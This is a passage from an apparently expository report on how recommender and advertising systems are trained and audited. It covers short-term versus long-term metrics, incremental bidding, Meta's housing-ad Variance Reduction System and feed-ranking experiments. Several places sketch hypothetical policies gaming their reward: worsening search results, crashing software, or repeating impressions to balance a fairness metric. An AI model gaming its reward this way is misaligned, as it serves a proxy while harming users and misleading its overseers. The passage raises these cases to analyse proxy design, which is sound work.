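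*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a later version of OneRec with separate output modules for watch time, shares and new videos. Each module fills a fixed quota of the candidates, so new videos are guaranteed a share instead of competing under one objective. In a seven-day test on Kwai, Kuaishou's Brazilian app, the measure for new videos rose by 2.09% and time in the app by 0.37% compared with a single-module version. With quotas, designers don't have to decide how many minutes of watch time a new video is worth, but they still have to choose the size of each quota. The test does not establish whether quotas could reverse a fall of 37% to 45%.

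### Small effects and short tests

Percentage increases can make changes in rare actions look more important than they are. If people comment on 24 of every 10,000 videos they watch, a 15% increase adds fewer than four comments per 10,000 videos. By contrast, a 0.47% increase in app time adds about 34 seconds a day for someone who uses the app for two hours. The companies mostly publish neither the underlying rates nor confidence intervals, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change mattered or how precisely the company measured it.

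Companies also have little reason to publish failures, and a version chosen because it did well in one test may do less well in the next.

Most of the tests were brief. Cai and colleagues trained their policies for a couple of days and measured the results within one day, and Kuaishou's main tests of both OneRec versions lasted a week. Yang and colleagues do not state how long Pinterest's tests lasted, and they acknowledge that their reward does not account for long-term effects. Only Meta's test lasted more than two months. It measured clicks and advertisers' use of the tool, but not whether Facebook users found the advertisements more useful or trusted them less.

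## Field experiments on what short-term metrics miss

Companies have also run experiments much longer than these tests, and a few have switched advertising off to measure its contribution. Most of these experiments did not involve reinforcement learning. Engineers changed the number of advertisements by a fixed rule, stopped a campaign or, in one case, introduced a bug. The results matter for a trained policy because a reward that uses the same metric misses the same effects, and training optimizes a metric much more aggressively than occasional product changes do.

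### Worse results, more searches

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again, and they clicked more advertisements because the ordinary results were less useful. Bing's executives had set share of searches and revenue per search as long-term goals. A policy trained on short-term versions of either goal could have earned more reward by making the search engine worse.

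Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions ÷ users) × (queries ÷ sessions)

An experiment's design fixes the number of users, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. Sessions per user should rise if people are satisfied, because they come back more often. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a fall can mean that people found the answer sooner or that they gave up. Suppose a typical user has 20 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 40 queries. If a fault raises queries per session to 2.3 and at first lowers sessions only to 19, total queries rise by 9%. If sessions later fall to 17, the total drops to 39.1, slightly below the original 40.

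Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the score it uses to judge experiments. This measure is close to the return-visit rewards described earlier, and it is very hard to change. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, note that running a test for longer makes it more sensitive to changes in click-through rate but not to changes in sessions per user. Kohavi (2016), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, says that one in 5,000 experiments (0.02%) improves sessions per user. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 125 apparent improvements in 5,000 tests, so nearly all of them would be false.

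Bing also constrains its revenue objective, by fixing the average space that advertisements may take up per query and maximising revenue within that limit. In one test described by Kohavi and Longbotham, adding extra links to advertisements raised revenue but hurt engagement. When Bing showed fewer advertisements to make room for the links, the change still earned tens of millions of dollars a year and had a neutral effect on users.

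### How Google measured advertisement blindness

People who see many poor advertisements gradually stop looking at them, which researchers call *ads blindness*. Good advertisements can have the opposite effect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that Google could not measure these learned effects simply by running an ordinary test for longer, because the immediate effect of showing more advertisements is usually much larger and shifts with the season and with other changes to the system.

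Their solution compares two groups that see the same thing today but saw different things before:

1. One group of users sees the new version every day for months.
2. Each day, a fresh random sample from a large pool sees the new version for that day only. On nearly all other days these users see the old version.
3. Engineers compare the two groups on the same day. Any difference in how readily they click must come from their past experience.

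*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes LinkedIn engineers' work on the same problem. A simpler design gives both groups the old version at the end of the test and looks for remaining differences, but it produces no results until then.

Google identified users by browser cookies. People delete cookies and use several devices, so some members of the long-exposure group had seen less of the new version than recorded, which would make the learned effect look too small. Hohnhold and colleagues think long-lived cookies are unlikely to have created a false effect, because the quality of the advertisements reliably predicted how users' behaviour changed.

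Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. The consequences for income follow from a simple identity:

revenue per search = advertisements per search × clicks per advertisement × price per click

A short test captures the extra advertisements and the immediate change in clicks, but little of the learned change. If that change eventually reaches L, then after t days it is about

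L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a search engine shows 10% more advertisements. Clicks per advertisement fall by 4% at once, because the added ones are less relevant, and prices stay the same. Users then learn to click 8% less, with τ at 60 days (all these numbers are invented).

| Time since the change | Learned fall in clicks per advertisement | Daily revenue compared with before |
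|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0% | +5.6% |
| Day 14 | 1.7% | +3.8% |
| Day 65 | 5.3% | about 0% |
| Day 90 | 6.2% | −1.0% |
| Eventually | 8.0% | −2.8% |

A team relying on a two-week test would approve a change that loses money in the long run. Even a long test can mislead the team if they look at average revenue over the whole period, because in this example that average stays above the old level until about day 167. A policy whose return covers only a session or a day would choose the extra advertisements every time. The identity leaves out any decline in how often people search, so the true loss could be larger.

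Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people's blindness to advertisements depends on the quality of those they have seen or clicked before, including the pages they led to. In 2011 Google changed its auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The paper describes this cut as positive for both users and the business.

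### Twenty-one months of audio advertisements

The internet radio service Pandora ran a longer and more varied test from 2014 to 2016. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed almost 35 million listeners whom Pandora randomly assigned to one of nine levels of advertising or to a control group. The nine levels combined three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of one, 1.5 or two advertisements per break. Some slots went unsold, and the experiment covered only mobile apps, so listeners in the lightest group actually heard 2.7 advertisements an hour and those in the heaviest group 5.0.

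Each additional advertisement per hour reduced listening time by 2.1% in the final month of the experiment. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. At first, 1% more advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end the reduction was 0.07%. A test of a month or two could therefore have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

About 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 42% from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who did not listen at all in the final month. A reward that counts only minutes per session would miss most of this loss.

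Extra advertising can still be profitable despite the larger long-run effect. One more advertisement per hour was a 27.6% increase over the control group's level. With 2.1% less listening, people would still hear about 25% more advertisements in total, so advertising income would rise unless the average price per advertisement fell by about a fifth. Heavier advertising also led more people to buy Pandora's advertisement-free subscription.

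When Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to Pandora data without the random assignment, the results suggested that more advertising went with fewer subscriptions, whereas the experiment found that it increased them. Advertisers pay more to reach some ages and cities than others, so listeners who hear many advertisements differ from those who hear few. A policy trained on such logs could make the same error about the effect of advertising, however long its horizon.

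A second Pandora experiment covered more than seven million users for 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening again took more than a year to stabilise, while subscriptions took less than six months. Giving different listeners different amounts of advertising could raise subscription profits without lowering advertising profits. Goli and colleagues note that this might leave consumers worse off, so even a correct measure of a company's long-run profit can be a poor proxy for its users' interests.

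Prominent advertising does not always drive people away. Goli and colleagues cite a study by Sahni and Zhang (2020) in which people used a search engine more when its advertisements were more prominent, perhaps because the ads contained useful information.

### E-mails that cost more than they earned

Amazon once scored its marketing e-mails by the revenue from purchases by people who clicked through. Kohavi (2023), who had managed the programme, explained in the talk *A/B Tests* that sending more e-mail could only raise this score, which led to spam. The team tried limiting each customer to one e-mail every few days, but a mediocre message could then block a better one the next day.

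The team solved the problem by changing the score:

score = revenue from clicks − number of people who unsubscribe × value lost for each

More than half of the campaigns then had a negative score. Suppose, for example, that an e-mail about a new book brings in $5,000 in orders, but 500 people unsubscribe. If each of them would have brought in another $14 through later e-mails, the loss is $7,000 and the score is −$2,000. Amazon would have sent this e-mail under the old score but would not send it under the new one.

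The new score also gave Amazon a reason to make unsubscribing less costly. By default, unsubscribing now removed people from only one type of e-mail, such as news about authors. If this change reduces the loss to $3 per unsubscriber, the same campaign scores +$3,500.

A company account from Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Why we cut email volume in half overnight* describes a 47-day British test in which people who received fewer, better-chosen messages produced more gross profit per message. That ratio can rise even when total profit falls, because the least profitable messages are cut first. In April 2025 Groupon cut e-mail to new subscribers worldwide by more than 80% in their first weeks. It reports that fewer people unsubscribed and that revenue held steady, but there was no comparison group because the change was worldwide.

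Amazon's corrected score can still overstate an e-mail's value because it gives the e-mail full credit for every order. If 200 of the 250 buyers would have bought the book anyway, the e-mail caused only $1,000 of sales, and its score would be −$500 even with the cheaper form of unsubscribing.

### Purchases that would have happened anyway

The online marketplace eBay tested the effect of its search advertising by switching some of it off. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that advertisements shown to people who had searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. These people were already trying to reach the site, and when there was no advertisement they clicked the free link in the search results instead.

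When eBay stopped buying such advertisements on Microsoft's MSN, clicks from MSN fell by 5.6%, according to the supplement to the paper (2015). Some of this fall could have been seasonal, so Blake and colleagues adjusted for it using clicks from Google, where eBay was still advertising, as a comparison. The adjusted results showed that free links had replaced almost all of the paid traffic. eBay then gave up these advertisements, which had cost more than $50 million a year.

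Ads on other search terms did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on ads shown to frequent customers, who bought just as much without them, so the average return was negative. A less familiar company might lose more by stopping its ads, especially if competitors took its place at the top of the page.

The problem extends beyond eBay. Goli and colleagues cite comparisons from 2019 and 2023 in which estimates of online advertising's effect from experiments often differed substantially from those based on non-experimental data.

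An auto-bidder can make the waste worse because it bids more for people with a higher predicted conversion rate, many of whom would buy without seeing the advertisement. Signs that someone is likely to buy include visiting a product page or putting an item in a basket. The lecture notes *Advertising Measurement* explain that advertisers already use these actions to choose whom to target. In this invented example, the platform credits an advertisement with every purchase that follows it, and a purchase is worth $20.

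| | Returning customer with a full basket | New visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the advertisement | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of buying with it | 10.5% | 2% |
| Credited purchases per 1,000 impressions | 105 | 20 |
| Caused purchases per 1,000 impressions | 5 | 10 |
| Bid that counts credited purchases | $2.10 | $0.40 |
| Actual value of the impression | $0.10 | $0.20 |

If impressions cost 15 cents each, the advertiser loses 5 cents on every returning customer and gains 5 cents on every new visitor. A bidder with a limited budget would still buy impressions for returning customers first. Its reports would look good, with a cost per credited purchase of $1.43 for returning customers and $7.50 for new visitors. But the cost per caused purchase is $30 for returning customers and $15 for new visitors. If the advertiser sets a target of $10 per purchase, the low reported cost also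 lets the bidder bid more.

The problem here is that the reward omits what would have happened without the advertisement, even though the predictions are accurate and the bidder maximises its reward. A supervised model with a bidding formula would make the same mistake. Random assignment does not correct this if an A/B test compares two bidders by credited purchases. The test has to count every purchase by everyone in each group, whether or not it is credited to an advertisement.

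### Surrogate measures

A *surrogate* is a short-term measure that predicts a long-term outcome. Netflix, for example, needs a faster measure than monthly cancellations to judge its experiments. Kohavi says the company used hours of streaming, divided into bands, because an extra hour matters more for someone who watches a few hours a month than for someone who watches 50 hours a week. Pinterest's 2026 rewards for early signs of long-term use, discussed earlier, apply a similar idea to training.

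A surrogate metric correctly predicts a change's long-term effect under two conditions. The change must affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogate, and the relationship between the two must be the same under the new policy as in the data used to estimate it. Bing's bug violated the second condition. More queries normally come from people who like a search engine, but the bug increased queries because people could not find what they wanted.

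A metric that correlates with a long-term outcome can still be a poor surrogate for it. Kohavi and Longbotham report that people who see more error messages and crashes in Microsoft's Office 365 are less likely to cancel, because heavy users encounter more errors and are also less likely to leave. A policy rewarded for crashes as a surrogate for loyalty could increase its reward by crashing the software, which would not make users more loyal.

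Google had better evidence for its surrogate, which predicts users' long-term response from the quality of the advertisements they see. Hohnhold and colleagues fitted it to the results of long experiments, not to correlations among ordinary users. But each experiment usually took about three months and provided only one data point. Several tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. The model covers changes to which advertisements appear and how many, but changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. A policy that searches thousands of options may choose some outside the range of the data that supports such a model.

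In 2024, researchers at Google and Yale proposed instead to treat users' blindness to advertisements as part of the state in a sequential decision problem. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* describes a model in which each user's click-through rate rises or falls with the quality of the advertisements shown so far. The auction accounts for how each advertisement will affect later clicks. A simplified version guarantees at least one-eighth of the best possible revenue, which is a weak guarantee in practice. The model maximises the platform's income, so users' satisfaction matters only as far as it affects their clicks.

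### Holdout groups

A *holdout group* is a random set of users who do not receive a company's changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a holdout group to measure their combined effect over a longer period. One such group at Facebook, about 0.5% of users, has seen no ads since 2013, and Collis and his co-authors used it as a nine-year experiment.

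Holdouts can reveal errors that are not visible in individual tests. Teams tend to launch the changes that looked best in testing, and some of those looked good by luck. If ten launches each showed a 1% gain but the holdout group is only 4% behind, more than half of the reported improvement was not real or did not last. The holdout result does not show which launches fell short, so it is of little use for assigning reward to a policy's individual actions.

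The comparison can also go wrong if analysts look only at people who are still active. Suppose 100 people listen for an average of ten hours a month, and a change drives away ten who listened for only four. The average among those who remain rises to 10.7 hours, although total listening has fallen by 4%. Goli and colleagues avoided this error by including people who had stopped listening.

### Bidding for caused purchases

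The direct repair for an auto-bidder is to pay only for the difference an advertisement makes, known as its *incremental* effect:

bid = value of a purchase × [P(purchase with the advertisement) − P(purchase without it)]

In the earlier example, this gives bids of 10 cents for the returning customer and 20 cents for the new visitor. At a price of 15 cents, the bidder would buy only the impression for the new visitor.

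The second probability is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the advertisement. The advertiser has to withhold advertisements from a random group and compare purchases between the groups, and it loses some sales by doing so.

The comparison also needs many users. Kohavi calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 5% relative increase in a 5% purchase rate requires about 121,000 users in each group. By the same formula, a purchase rate of 0.5% would require about 1.3 million per group. Few campaigns are that large, and a bidder needs separate estimates for many kinds of impression within each one.

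With smaller samples, statistically significant estimates are mostly wrong in size. Kohavi simulated tests that had only a 10% chance of detecting a true 5% increase. Those that reached statistical significance showed an average gain of 19.3%, and 3.6% of them had the wrong sign. A bidder that moves money towards the largest measured effects would therefore often be responding to chance, replacing the omission in the original reward with reward-model error.

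The result also depends on how long the comparison runs. If an advertisement makes someone buy shoes on Tuesday instead of Friday, a two-day comparison counts a caused purchase and a one-week comparison counts none. Both comparisons miss a purchase by someone who remembers the advertisement three months later. Advertisers may also resist a bidder that works well, because it can raise the cost per credited purchase. In the example, switching from returning customers to new visitors raises that cost from $1.43 to $7.50, even though it halves the cost per caused purchase.

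## Outside audits of deployed systems

Researchers outside a company cannot run its experiments, but they can buy advertisements, recruit volunteers or install software that records what people see. The most detailed outside audit of a system trained by reinforcement learning examined housing advertisements on Facebook. Meta built that system after earlier audits showed that its ordinary ad delivery favoured some groups of people over others.

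### Skewed delivery under neutral targeting

For *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting, but the audiences still differed sharply. According to Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, the audience was 72% white and 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

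Facebook's auction can produce such a skew even if nobody intends it, because it weights each bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click for a cashier job, and the system predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. The advertisement is worth 2 cents when shown to a woman and 1 cent when shown to a man. If the best competing advertisement is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, only women see the advertisement for the job, although a third of the interested people are men.

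Ali and colleagues also tested whether people's reactions to the advertisements caused the skew. They made some images almost transparent, so people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered stereotypically male images more to men and stereotypically female ones more to women, which suggests that automatic predictions from the image caused much of the skew.

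Later audits found similar patterns. Brody describes a test in which researchers ran the same job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn and found a statistically significant gender skew only on Facebook. In another study, 58% of neutrally targeted credit advertisements reached a larger share of men than of women, although women received more advertisements on average. A 2024 study found that Facebook disproportionately showed public college advertisements to white users and for-profit college advertisements to Black users.

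According to Brody, Meta argues that people get the advertisements most relevant to them and that differences even out at scale. Brody, who formerly led the legal team behind a lawsuit over the education advertisements, replies that a group's average interest does not justify withholding an opportunity from an individual. In July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss that lawsuit, but it has not decided whether the allegations are true.

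An auction with supervised click predictions is enough to cause this skew, even without reinforcement learning. The reward or ranking formula leaves out who sees the opportunity.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The US government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its housing advertisements broke the Fair Housing Act, and they settled the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta (2023) describes the VRS as an offline reinforcement learning system that adjusts bids so that the people who see a housing advertisement resemble those who could have seen it.

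The system compares two distributions. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advertisements, of any kind, that the targeted users saw in the last 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this advertisement's impressions. The variance is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

with the sum running over the groups. If the eligible ratios are 50% for men and 50% for women, and the advertisement's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Roughly, this is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another. Meta calculates it separately for gender and for race, with four racial categories.

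The baseline gives more weight to people who see more advertisements. If 1,000 eligible men saw 300 advertisements each last month and 1,000 eligible women saw 450 each, the eligible ratio for women is 60%. Showing the housing advertisement equally to men and women would give a variance of 10%.

The settlement does not require low variance for every advertisement. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within each limit. These are the final targets, which applied from the end of 2023:

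| Limit on variance | Advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions | All advertisements with at least 300 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% for gender | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| At most 10% for estimated race | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| At most 5% for gender | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| At most 5% for estimated race | 61.0% | 56.8% |

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system changes delivery. Advertisements in Meta's auction compete on total value, and the VRS multiplies the bid:

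total value = multiplier × bid × predicted action rate + quality score

Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click, the predicted click rate is 1% and the quality score is worth 0.5 cents. The bid times the click rate is 2 cents, so the advertisement's total value is 2.5 cents and it loses to a competing advertisement worth 2.8 cents. A multiplier of 1.2 on the 2 cents raises the total to 2.9 cents, and the advertisement wins. For a user from a group that has already received too many impressions, a multiplier of 0.8 would lower the total to 2.1 cents.

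The state combines the latest variance measurements with a list of numbers summarising the person who might see the advertisement. The action is to raise or lower the multiplier, and the training objective is to reduce the variance. The policy adjusts the multiplier through the mechanism that also paces the advertiser's budget.

The policy does not receive anyone's gender or race. Meta takes gender from users' profiles, estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and gives the policy only group totals with random noise added to protect privacy. But the summary of a person's activity may still contain clues to their gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it used the demographic data directly.

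### Thirty-six paired campaigns

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by running each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The six advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. Each was tested separately for race and gender, with three audiences per test, making 36 pairs.

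The researchers drew each audience of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Every campaign cost $20 and ran for 24 hours. Meta does not report viewers' race, so the researchers included only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others. They could then tell viewers' race from Meta's report of where people saw the advertisement.

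The VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance needed less correction because it was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without the VRS.

The baseline behind these figures is somewhat circular. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the VRS switched on. If the system had steered every advertisement towards the same wrong mix, the results would still have looked like success. However, the estimates were close to the make-up of the audiences after Meta had matched the voter records to accounts. For Black users, for example, the estimated eligible ratio was 42%, and their share of the matched accounts was about 43%.

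The improvement came with a 9.82% fall in mean reach, the number of different people who saw the advertisement. The cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12.02%. Most of that increase follows from the lower reach, because on a fixed budget a 9.8% fall in reach raises the cost per person by about 11%.

The researchers also looked at which groups lost reach in the six pairs for the hair product, which Facebook normally showed more to Black users and women. In four pairs, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared. In a fifth, one group lost substantial reach without a corresponding gain for the other.

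Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets, but it seemed to have much less effect on them. The hair advertisement went 60–65% to Black users without the VRS, 43–44% when labelled as housing, and 55–60% when labelled as employment or credit. This comparison used only one advertisement and three audiences, so other advertisements might give different results.

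### What the variance metric misses

The settlement counts every impression, including repeat impressions to the same person. Imana and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that shows a job to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times. Each gender has received 100 impressions, so the variance is zero against an even baseline, although only one woman has seen the job. A policy trained on this metric gets no extra reward for reaching 100 different women, and will learn to repeat impressions if that is the easier way to balance the totals.

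The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Since 19% of the larger advertisements may exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could in principle exempt the biggest campaigns. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using 32,867 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions. Exempting the largest 19% would leave out 78.9% of the impressions, compared with about 19% if the exemptions were random. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and housing campaigns may vary less in size than political ones.

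Finally, a platform can reach equality by showing an advertisement to fewer people. If 600 men and 400 women would each see it once, showing it to only 400 of the men brings the variance from an even baseline to zero, but 200 men lose the opportunity without any more women seeing the advertisement. The results for the hair product suggest that something like this happened, although Meta may not have intended it.

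The VRS also measures race and gender separately. Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that it does not address discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. For example, an advertisement whose audience is half Black men and half white women can have zero variance for both race and gender without reaching any Black women.

The official review could not detect most of these problems. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, checked Meta's sampling, race estimates and calculations. Because it lacked detailed data for the period under review, it supplemented its analysis with an artificial dataset. According to Imana and colleagues, it received totals by group but no information about advertisers' costs. It also ran no test advertisements. It could therefore check whether Meta's reported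 numbers met the targets, but not whether more people heard about housing.

### Splitting the budget instead

Balancing an advertisement's audience between groups may unavoidably reduce its reach if one group is more expensive to reach. Suppose an impression costs 1 cent for group A and 1.5 cents for group B, and nobody sees the advertisement twice. A budget of $20 reaches 2,000 people if all of them belong to group A, but only 1,600 if it reaches 800 from each group.

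To find out whether the loss under the VRS was larger than necessary, Imana and colleagues compared a single $20 campaign under the VRS with a simple alternative, which divided $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people, and did so for Black, white, male and female users. They also cost less per person.

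Equal budgets can produce unequal delivery. In the invented example, $10 for each group would reach 1,000 people from group A and 667 from group B, which is more people in total than under an even split but fewer from group B. In the real tests, all the groups tended to gain, so price differences between groups cannot be the whole explanation. The VRS probably spent some of the money inefficiently, perhaps by bidding high late in the day to correct a skew from the first few hours. The researchers report reach and cost for the split campaigns but not their variance, so it is unclear whether this method would meet the settlement's targets.

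Most housing advertisers could not split their budgets this way themselves. Meta does not allow them to target a specific gender, according to its developer page *Special Ad Categories*. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets for them, using the race estimates it already makes for the VRS. They also recommend measuring reach instead of impressions, requiring that total delivery not fall, and having Meta bear part of the cost.

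### Limits of the audit and the system's status

The researchers could not test real housing advertisements without the VRS, because Meta requires advertisers to label them. They labelled other advertisements as housing, so the results show how the system treats advertisements for a hair product or a university. An advertisement for a flat might compete with different advertisements. The label also restricts targeting, although both copies of each advertisement used the same settings.

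The two copies ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. Repeating each test on three audiences only partly solves this. The budgets were also small and the campaigns short. The VRS took a few hours to start working, so it may do better, or cost less, in a campaign that lasts for weeks. Meta says advertisements with few impressions are difficult for the system because they give it fewer chances to find a good strategy. The average changes in reach and cost are reported without margins of error.

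In its own account, Meta acknowledges that the system must reduce variance for several characteristics without consistently putting one first, and that it is unlikely to achieve every goal perfectly. The account does not cover what balanced delivery costs advertisers.

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no extension or early end. Meta's page for developers, updated in May 2026, still required advertisers to label housing advertisements and restricted how those advertisements could be targeted, but it did not mention the VRS. There is no public confirmation of whether Meta kept the system running or switched it off once the obligation ended.

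### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Auditors of recommenders can ask people directly whether they want what the system shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked largely by predicted engagement, and the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Participants answered questions about posts from both sources, including whether they wanted to see them.

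Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the political posts in the chronological feed. Across posts of all kinds, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Ranking by engagement therefore reflected what people wanted to some extent overall, but failed to do so for political content.

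The researchers then re-ranked the collected posts by what each participant said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but also reduced posts from the other political side, so a feed that follows people's stated preferences could strengthen echo chambers. Stated preferences are a proxy too, and people may claim to want more respectable content than they would read.

The result fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people click on things they would rather not see. Twitter's ranker combined supervised predictions with fixed weights, so the result does not reveal a fault of reinforcement learning. A chronological feed is also not a neutral standard, because it favours accounts that post often.

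### Experiments that changed people's feeds

A feed can contain more hostility without making its readers more hostile in the long run. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the usual one for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

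People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility towards the other side did not change measurably. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

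These experiments are strong, but their scope is narrow. Participants had used the ordinary feed for years, and three months without it may not undo its effects. Everyone else kept the ordinary feed, so politicians and publishers had no reason to change what they posted. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) also found that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary feed during the study to show less untrustworthy news, so the chronological feed was compared with a more cautious algorithm than usual.

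Two later trials on X did find effects, and neither needed the company's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The trial does not establish how long the change lasts.

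*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, offers a possible reason why Meta's experiments found nothing. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one took more conservative positions on some current issues. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the new accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither switch significantly changed people's hostility towards the other party. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could miss this kind of influence.

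This comes closer to the preference influence studied in simulations, because a ranking system changed both opinions and later behaviour. But no one has shown that the change increased the system's reward, or that X's ranker had learned to cause it.

### What auditors can learn without seeing the reward

The same skew can have different causes. If 70% of the people who see a job advertisement are men, the system may be predicting that men are more likely to click. Or it may predict equal interest, but the advertisement loses auctions for women because other advertisers pay more to reach them. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that this kind of competition largely explained why fewer women than men saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology. Correcting the click predictions would fix the skew only if the predictions caused it.

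A well-designed test can rule out some explanations. The transparent images separated the system's predictions from people's reactions, and the housing label let Imana and colleagues compare delivery with and without the VRS. Surveys can reveal an omission by measuring something the ranking ignores, as on Twitter, but they cannot distinguish a badly chosen weight from a poor prediction, since either could push an unwanted post to the top.

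The VRS audit could go further than most because Meta had published the system's objective, so the researchers could check both whether the system achieved it and what was lost in the process. They could not see the multipliers, so they could not tell how much of the lost reach came from an objective that leaves out reach and how much from a policy that had learned to bid inefficiently. They propose giving auditors privacy-protected access to the values that decide each auction, which would let auditors calculate how much of a skew comes from the predictions and how much from competing bids.

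## Company records, court cases and regulators' findings

The cases below come from leaked documents, lawsuits and official investigations. In most of them, supervised predictions and a formula are enough to explain what happened, and it is unknown whether reinforcement learning played any part.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later leaked internal documents that included the point system used for MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the system in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*.

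| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Without these, a holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points. A post that starts a quarrel, with 10 likes, 4 angry reactions and 3 long comments, would earn 10 + 20 + 90, or 120. A comment's tone did not affect the score.

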